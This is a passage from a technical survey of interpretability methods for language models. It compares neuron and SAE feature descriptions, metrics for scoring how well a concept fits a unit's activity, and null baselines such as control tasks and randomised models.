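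4. Sort the features by fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts is a detector of that word. One whose activation spreads over a whole phrase represents a relationship. One in layer 7 or later that peaks mostly on words such as "is" promotes a particular output, a type called "Say X".
5. Name the groups. A word detector takes the name of its word. An output feature that peaks on "is" takes the name of the next content word, so a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say Austin".

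Birardi tested the method on five prompts with the model Gemma 2 2B. On average, 54% of the influence from the input to the answer passed through the features it kept, compared with 70% for the full graphs. How the method groups the features hardly affects these figures. To judge the grouping, Birardi compared it with two standard clustering methods on one prompt, about Michael Jordan. Features in the same group peaked on the same token 42.5% of the time, against 18.3% and 30.1% for the alternatives. But the method's rules sort features by where they peak, which favors it on this measure. Birardi also tuned the methods on prompts that appear in the evaluation, with no separate test set.

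Birardi states that the validation is correlational and leaves ablation tests (switching features off) and steering tests (setting their activations artificially) to future work. Such tests are needed because the paper found a correlation of only 0.02 across features between activation strength and influence on the answer. A feature can therefore respond strongly and consistently to "Texas" while contributing little to the answer "Austin".

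A language model can also do the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) prompts a model with the 50 most influential features and has it group those that share a meaning. The model is told to put features for grammatical patterns under "Ungrouped" instead of forming groups for them. This makes a graph about state capitals easier to read, but it leaves grammar out of the concept library. In a circuit that matches verbs to their subjects, the most important features could go unlabeled.

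### Circuits made of neurons

Subject-verb agreement is the main test in Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which asks whether circuits need SAE or transcoder features at all. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should favour "are" over "is". The measure *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of everything outside it with its average over a dataset, and calculated

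$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}$$

If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 when every unit is set to its average value, and 3.6 when only the units outside the circuit are, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's units to their average values and leaving the rest of the model intact. This should bring the same ratio close to zero.

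About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly as few as with SAE features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer, after a second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. Estimating each neuron's influence more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

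The result makes neurons a reasonable unit for scoring a circuit fragment. They are part of the model itself, whereas an SAE only approximates a layer and leaves some of it unexplained. But even when a circuit has few neurons, they can all be hard to describe.

In a second experiment, the method found a circuit of 257 neurons that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B used when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A local score for these 23 would look good partly because the researchers chose them for their descriptions, and it would leave out the other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit.

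Some of the group names also go beyond the descriptions of their members. The "Dallas" group consists of a neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. Steering gives such names some independent support. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a constant and observed the model's answer. For five of the six groups, the answer changed in a way that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

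A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping. It gives each neuron one profile of how much each input token contributes to its activation and another of how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match, because the method takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposed effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

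However, the groups were not clearly separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every neuron is much closer to its own group than to any other, separation was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. The researchers also set the number of groups by hand, and this choice changes which sets of neurons there are to describe before anyone measures how well a description fits.

ADAG then has language models describe each group and scores the descriptions by how well another model can predict the group's profiles from them. For eight groups in the state-capitals task, descriptions by people and by models scored about equally well on the input side, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. On the output side, the models' descriptions averaged 0.81 and the people's 0.65. Some of that lead may arise because ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score.

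### Information that can be read and information that is used

A trained probe can combine units in a way that the model never does. In the example of units 1 and 2, later layers might use only unit 1, as an indicator of "A or B". The probe could still decode B from the pair, but B would play no part in the model's output.

Palit and colleagues examined this gap by building two attribution graphs for the same prompt, one for the model's next token, as usual, and one for the score of a trained probe for a concept such as toxicity. They then switched off the features that appeared only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table shows their results for two concepts in Gemma 2 2B.

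| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the features behind a trained probe's score are mostly not the ones that drive generation. For toxicity, the second and third rows support this well. The last row complicates it, because switching off the shared features lowers the toxicity score slightly more than switching off the probe's own features. For truthfulness, the shared features affect the score about three times as much as the probe's own. In the smaller model Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the probe's own features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. The experiment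 also records only the next token, so it could miss effects on later text.

The same gap affects descriptions of single features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature that is active on text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature's inputs and its effect on the output together suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither reveals alone.

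Two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, describe a feature by its effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and lists the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

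Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these output-based descriptions with ordinary ones based on strongly activating text. The input test measured whether sentences written from a description activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. For the output test, the model wrote text while the researchers amplified either the feature or one of two random features. A language model then had to use the description to pick out the feature's text, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Ordinary descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones did better on the output test, often by wide margins. TokenChange had an advantage on the output test because both involve amplifying the feature. Combining the two kinds generally gave the best results on both tests.

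Golimblevskaia and colleagues report a less encouraging result for transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far steering a feature moved the output towards the concept in its description, on a scale from 0 to 1. No method, including versions that added the tokens a feature promotes, scored above 0.05 in any of the four layers they tested. Some of the same descriptions, however, scored above 0.8 on a measure of how much more strongly the features responded to the concept than to ordinary text.

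These results are a good reason to require an ablation or steering test before claiming that a group of units explains what a model does. The test should cover the whole group, because if two units carry the same information, switching off one may change nothing even though switching off both removes the concept. Sajjad and colleagues note that searching for such groups by ablation means trying every combination, and 20 units already have more than a million. If *S* is fixed in advance, no search is needed, and one can switch off all of *S* and compare the effect with that of switching off other groups of the same size.

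A small effect from switching off a neuron doesn't prove that the neuron's label is wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron for French text in the smallest Pythia model, the model's prediction loss on French rose by 8%. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. However, the largest model has more than 40 times as many neurons, and other neurons may perform part of the same function.

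However, requiring an effect on the output would rule out some useful cases. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...". The model may safely continue with "removed", and a graph of that token may not show that the model recognised the message as toxic. Someone monitoring the model for toxic content can still use a trained probe to detect it, even if this information does not affect the next word.

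For monitoring, it matters more whether the concept can still be read on new kinds of input, which is easier to predict if we know which features the trained probe relies on. In Gemma 2 2B, much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. A monitor built on them would probably miss a threat in polite language. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responded to place names. This suited a dataset with false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin", but the feature would be of little use for detecting a false claim in medicine.

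## Measuring how well a concept fits a unit's activity

The methods described so far score concepts in different ways. Network Dissection uses IoU, Bills and colleagues use a correlation, and SAGE counts how many generated sentences activate a feature. Most of these scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, and some can be close to 1 for a bad description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in a single notation, called NeuronEval, and uses it to test 18 metrics.

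### Two vectors and four counts

For a probing dataset of *n* inputs, the activation vector *a* lists the unit's activation on each input, and the concept vector *c* lists how much each input shows the concept, from 0 to 1. A metric turns the two vectors into one number. In this notation, evaluations differ only in the metric, the source of the concept values, the choice of inputs, and whether each vector entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs should not be the ones used to produce the description, since the description may fit those too well.

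Many metrics need yes-or-no values. Usually, a unit counts as highly active on a fixed share of the inputs that activate it most, such as the top 5%, and a concept counts as present when its value is at least 0.5. Each input then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the unit is highly active and whether the concept is present.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit highly active | TP (true positives) | FN (false negatives) |
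| Unit not highly active | FP (false positives) | TN (true negatives) |

The names treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. A false positive is an input where the description fits but the unit is quiet. The four basic metrics are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

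Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that strongly activate the unit. Some researchers, including Yan and colleagues, swap the two names because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept. The account of trained probes above also uses the swapped names. Swapping the names changes neither F1 nor IoU. These two scores always rank concepts in the same order because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

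Other metrics use the graded values. Pearson correlation compares how the two vectors vary around their averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

For the AUC, pick one input *i* on which the unit is highly active and one input *j* on which it is not. The AUC is the probability that the first has the higher concept value, with ties counting half:

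$$\text{AUC} = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j)$$

Yan and colleagues derive bounds on a measure that instead compares activations between inputs with and without the concept. Kopf and colleagues use the same measure for PRISM, and Oikarinen and colleagues call it the inverse AUC.

The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, avoids a fixed cut-off for the concept. Lower the cut-off step by step from the highest concept value, and compute the precision $P_m$ and recall $R_m$ at each step. Then, starting from $R_0 = 0$,

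$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_m (R_m - R_{m-1})\,P_m$$

### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues use six images to show how these metrics can disagree. The images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the first three, so "pet" is the right description. Their example covers recall, precision and IoU. The last two columns below apply the other formulas to the same images.

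| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 are higher for "pet" than for any other concept. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six images show an animal, so the concept vector doesn't vary. Adding some photographs of furniture to the dataset would make this correlation defined.

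Recall's weakness affects many published results, because the most common test with human raters measures mostly recall. Raters usually see only strongly activating inputs, as they did for Bau and colleagues. This avoids labeling the inputs on which the unit is inactive, but raters would accept "animal" for the pets neuron every time. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric without this kind of flaw.

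### Missing labels and extra labels

They turned the example into two tests that any metric can take. Both start from a unit and its correct concept.

- In the Missing Labels Test, each positive label has a 50% chance of becoming 0. The result imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the Extra Labels Test, randomly chosen inputs without the concept receive a positive label until the number of positives has roughly doubled. The result imitates a description that is too broad.

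The score should fall in both cases. After rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1, Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001.

In an invented example of a rare concept, a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, exactly those that show the concept, so every metric below starts at 1. The first test reduces the number of labels from 100 to 50, and the second increases it from 100 to 200.

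| Metric | 50 labels (too narrow) | 200 labels (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree, hardly changes because nearly all inputs are true negatives. The AUC also hardly changes when a description is too broad, because it counts the 100 wrong labels as a fraction of the 99,900 inputs on which the unit is inactive, even though they are half of all the labels. F1, IoU and AUPRC leave out true negatives. Correlation includes them, but it divides by the spread of the concept vector, which is small for a rare concept, so 100 wrong labels still make a large difference.

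Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, which covered image classifiers and language models, final and hidden layers, and directions found by trained probes. They also simulated ideal units whose activations perfectly match a concept, for concepts present in 0.01% to almost 50% of inputs. A metric passed if, on average, more than 90% of units had a lower score in every version of both tests.

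The full list includes a few more metrics. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of the remaining inputs that lack the concept. "Inverse" again means that unit and concept swap roles. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. MAD is the unit's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean on the rest. WPMI is CLIP-Dissect's preferred measure. "Top-and-random" means that half of the inputs in the sample come from the unit's strongest activations. The percentages are the results for real units.

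| Metric | Score fell, Missing Labels | Score fell, Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | Borderline |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
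| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | Fail |

Precision scores 46% rather than 0% in the first test because deleting labels at random leaves it unchanged on average, so it falls slightly about half the time by chance. Of the two borderline metrics, WPMI passes with some settings of its penalty but not others, and inverse AUPRC fails only when about half of all inputs show the concept.

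Whether a metric passes a test depends on its average over settings, and results in individual settings can differ. Removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units in the final layer of a network that classifies places. AUC passed both tests on a dataset of bird photographs in which every concept appears in at least 5% of images, but it failed on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in which each class makes up about 0.1% of images. Results for low-frequency concepts are the relevant ones for SAE features, which activate rarely.

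Random labels are a crude stand-in for a description that is too broad, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The same metrics passed, and they call the results essentially identical, but some of the figures changed a lot. Balanced accuracy, for example, fell for 65% of units when the test used real categories and for none when it used random labels.

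### Why oversampling high activations breaks correlation

Correlation passes on a random sample of inputs but fails on a top-and-random sample, which combines highly activating inputs with random ones. Bills and colleagues used this sampling method for their neuron descriptions, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones.

In the rare-concept example, 100 of the 200 labels are wrong, all on inputs where the unit is quiet. The strongly activating half of the sample therefore can't contain any of them, and the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one is about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of samples, the broad description looks perfect. The simulation with ideal units gave a similar result, with the extra labels lowering the correlation in only 2.7% of trials at this frequency.

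Weighting each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents removes the sampling bias on average. This doesn't help much with a sample this small, though, because most samples would still contain none of the wrong labels.

### Units with known concepts

In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each metric could identify a unit's correct concept. They took units whose concepts they knew, mostly from final layers, and used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a concept in the library. They then ranked the pairs by score and again computed AUPRC, which is 1 when every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and roughly 0 for random guessing.

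Correlation had the highest average score across ten settings (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814). Recall averaged 0.672, correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.661, and Spearman correlation 0.085. Metrics that use graded activations tended to do better than those that need a cut-off, probably because a cut-off discards information and no single cut-off suits every unit.

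Recall's score depends heavily on the library, which the average doesn't show. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, recall scored 0.999 when the library contained only those classes, but 0.083 when the researchers added 400 broader categories and matching units. A unit for beagles has perfect recall for both "beagle" and "dog", so recall can't distinguish the two, but the first library didn't include "dog". Correlation's score fell only from 1.000 to 0.940. An open library, with descriptions at every level of generality, is much more like the second library than the first.

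Even correlation sometimes did badly. It scored 0.468 on directions that a trained probe had found for 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, and no other metric did better.

### Four scores that use a language model

For units in language models, labels for every token are rarely available, so a scorer supplies the concept values. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four such scores for SAE features. For each score, the scorer receives the feature's description and a set of texts.

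| Score | What the scorer sees and does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reads texts and predicts the feature's activation from 0 to 10 | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Reads the 10 texts that activate the feature most and 10 random texts that don't, and says which fit the description | AUC for separating the two groups |
| Fuzzing | Reads activating texts with some tokens marked, and says whether every marked token fits the description | AUC for separating correctly from incorrectly marked texts |
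| Purity | Rates ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they show the concept | Average precision when activation ranks the texts, leaving out those rated 1 |

Simulation comes from Bills and colleagues, who had the scorer predict one activation per token. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it the same way, although in their printed prompt the scorer is told to give one number per text. A description might identify the right texts but the wrong words in them, which per-text predictions would not detect.

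Average precision uses a list of texts ranked from most to least strongly activating. For each text that shows the concept, we compute the share of texts up to and including that one that show it. The score is the average of these shares. If the first and third texts in a list of three show the concept, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

The two tests were not run on these four scores themselves, but the scores' formulas suggest how they would do. Detection is an AUC on a top-and-random sample, so it should give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to code in the programming language Dart, its description is "computer code", and 5% of random texts contain code. All ten activating texts fit the description, and so do 5% of the others on average, which gives an expected detection score of 0.975. Fuzzing uses only texts that activate the feature,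 so it can show that a description points to the wrong words, but not that it also fits many texts that don't activate the feature. Purity has the same formula as the inverse AUPRC, which did well in both tests, so it should do well too, but only if the rated texts are a fair sample. A separate problem is how much all four scores change when someone repeats the measurement.

### An audit of descriptions with high scores

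*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a high simulation score means that a description is accurate. Bills and colleagues (2023) had published descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, of which roughly 1,700 scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues drew 300 of these at random and checked whether each neuron activated on the text its description picks out, and only on that text.

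To measure precision, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, and then recorded whether the neuron was active on them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed wrong and ambiguous ones. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those passages fit the description.

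Across the neurons, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. F1 was zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions carried information, but they were still wrong about half the time. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

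F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with, so this result doesn't show that the original score is worthless in general. The recall figure may also understate how good the descriptions are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, while Bills and colleagues had claimed only that such descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is harder to explain this way.

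Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how excerpts were sampled. The original score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of the cases it covers.

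They also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions by training a probe to predict the concept from the whole group. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen, but sixteen randomly chosen neurons from the same layer already reached 0.69. Most of a large group's apparent fit may therefore come from the trained probe, and a group's score means little without a comparison to random neurons.

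### Why generated inputs favour narrow concepts

Huang and colleagues used generated sentences for only half of their audit, but several other methods rely almost entirely on generated inputs. A model writes texts or draws images from the description, and these count as showing the concept, while ordinary inputs from a dataset count as not showing it. Some of the ordinary inputs do show the concept but haven't been labelled. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept vector is therefore missing labels from the start, much as in their first test.

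Researchers who work this way tend to use metrics that missing labels barely affect, such as the inverse AUC or MAD. This is sensible given the data, but the same tolerance means that these metrics barely penalize a description that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to every day of the week and its description is "Wednesday". All the generated sentences mention Wednesday and activate the neuron. Few random texts mention any day of the week, so the neuron is almost always more active on the generated sentences, and the inverse AUC is close to 1 even though the description omits six of the seven days.

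For SAGE, Han and colleagues report the share of generated sentences that activate a unit. This measures precision, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving out some of what activates the unit. That fits the drift towards narrow triggers that He and colleagues suspected in SAEExplainer.

One reasonable remedy is to compute precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. People could make the judgments needed for recall, since they would need to look only at strongly activating inputs. Another is to ignore which description produced an input and have a separate model judge whether each input, generated or real, contains the concept. This takes more resources but allows any metric.

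### Choosing a metric

If reliable labels exist for all inputs, correlation is the best default. It passed both tests, came first on units with known concepts and needs no cut-off. If a model estimates the concept values, AUPRC may be better. It came first, and correlation second, in all three settings where an image-text model supplied the values. F1 or IoU suits pixel-level labels and units that are naturally on or off, but the result depends on the cut-off for a high activation. Recall, precision and both kinds of AUC are useful only when combined with a metric that has the opposite bias. The error bounds that Yan and colleagues derived for the inverse AUC are also wide for rare concepts.

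A paper should name the metric beside every score. In the example with 100,000 inputs, the same overly broad description scored 0.50 by IoU, 0.67 by F1, 0.71 by correlation and 0.9995 by AUC.

A good metric must pass the two tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues say clearly that passing them isn't enough. Cosine similarity passes both but has a serious flaw. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of units, its score for finding the right concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores of all the other metrics didn't change. Such a shift doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation is a safer choice because it subtracts the averages first, which removes the shift.

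The evidence for hidden units is also weaker than the pass marks suggest. These units have no known concepts, so the tests used whichever concept had the highest IoU, which favors IoU and F1. The comparison on final-layer units, whose concepts are known, doesn't correct for this because those units may behave differently from hidden ones.

Finally, both tests assume that the original labels are right. Suppose the labels come from a model that classifies wolves as dogs. A unit that responds to dogs and wolves will then score higher for "dog" than a unit that responds only to dogs, under any of the five metrics that pass.

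## Setting the zero and the top of the scale

A raw score from even a good metric means little alone. It depends on what the score would have been with nothing to find (the null) and on how high it could have gone (the ceiling). The usual correction is

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{null}}}$$

A score equal to the null becomes 0, a score equal to the ceiling becomes 1, and anything below the null becomes negative. The faithfulness measure for circuits has this form, with the full model as the ceiling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same form for its "probe error reduction", which divides a trained probe's error by its error on randomly permuted targets and subtracts the result from 1. When error is 1 minus accuracy, this is the formula above with a ceiling of 1.

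The choice of null can change the result completely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that have some parameters fixed at or near random values. The table rescales two of the paper's results with a ceiling of 1. In the description test, a language model uses a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. In the probing test, a trained probe predicts a concept from the single most relevant feature.

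| Test | Ordinary SAE | Rescaled, null = guessing (0.50) | Random SAE | Rescaled, null = random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The 0.80 is evidence that the descriptions predict activations much better than guessing, but not that training the whole SAE made its features easier to describe. The relevant figure for that second claim is 0.23. It is uncertain because the description results come from a single training run and the denominator is only 0.13, so raising the ordinary SAE's score by 0.01 would raise the rescaled score by 0.08.

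### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest null shuffles the concept labels across inputs and leaves the activations unchanged. Averaging the score over many shuffles gives the score expected for unrelated activations and labels with the same frequencies. This average is about 0 for correlation and 0.5 for AUC, but for accuracy it can be close to 1 when the concept is rare.

A full shuffle also destroys patterns unrelated to the concept, which can make the null too easy to beat. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), trained probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label,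 to measure how well a probe can do using only position. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The trained probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same approach would help with the chest X-ray neuron that responds to a hospital's markings. Shuffling the opacity labels within each hospital preserves any link between hospital and opacity in the null, so that link would not count toward the neuron's score.

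Trained probes need a further check because they can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

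Barez and colleagues use the same formula but describe the control as random labels assigned to inputs. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, memorising the training examples doesn't help on new text, and the control accuracy falls to chance. Hewitt and Liang's version gives a higher null because each word keeps its random tag in new sentences.

The table gives their results in percentages, with a last column that applies the rescaling formula.

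| Trained probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.90 |
| With one hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 |

The more flexible probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it is far better at memorising. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units instead of 1,000 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang also ask which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better, since layer 1 has the higher accuracy and layer 2 the higher selectivity. The two layers' rescaled scores are equal. Subtracting the null can therefore lead to a different conclusion than rescaling by it, so it is best to report the raw score and the null as well.

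However, a high control score may not be caused by the trained probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. A word's representation usually identifies the word, and in a control task the word determines the answer.

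A probe trained on a single unit can memorise little, so control tasks matter most for large sets of units. For a group, randomly chosen units can also serve as the null. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, sixteen neurons with similar descriptions had an F1 of 0.73, which rescales to 0.13 with this null and a ceiling of 1.

### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of random SAE for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features:

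- In one, the features' output directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to activate them.
- In another, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the output directions are learned.
- In the third, the output directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values is at least 0.8.

The third version came closest to ordinary SAEs on descriptions, and some of its features looked quite abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". But this version isn't really random, because a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point, while two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

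The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a description accuracy above 0.7. On a test of whether changing features can edit one fact without disturbing others, SAEs with fixed output directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. But in probing, SAEs with fixed directions matched ordinary ones at one setting, both scoring 0.70. The evidence that training the SAE adds little is therefore strong for probing with one feature and weaker for descriptions. All three versions used activations from a trained language model, so the results can't show whether training the language model mattered.

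### Untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomising the language model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, even if the same token had occurred before.

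Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens fit each description (the fuzzing test). In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with fresh vectors stayed near chance. A randomised network still carries information about which word it received, and this seems to be enough for many features to get a good description.

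The examples support this explanation. In a model with trained embeddings but otherwise random weights, the top examples for one feature all contained "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Some descriptions were plausible but wrong. In a fully randomised model, a feature active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, was described as relating to people or entities with authority over something.

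Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained model but remained low in the randomised models. Only the trained model produced features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that an average description score can't show what SAEs have found, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

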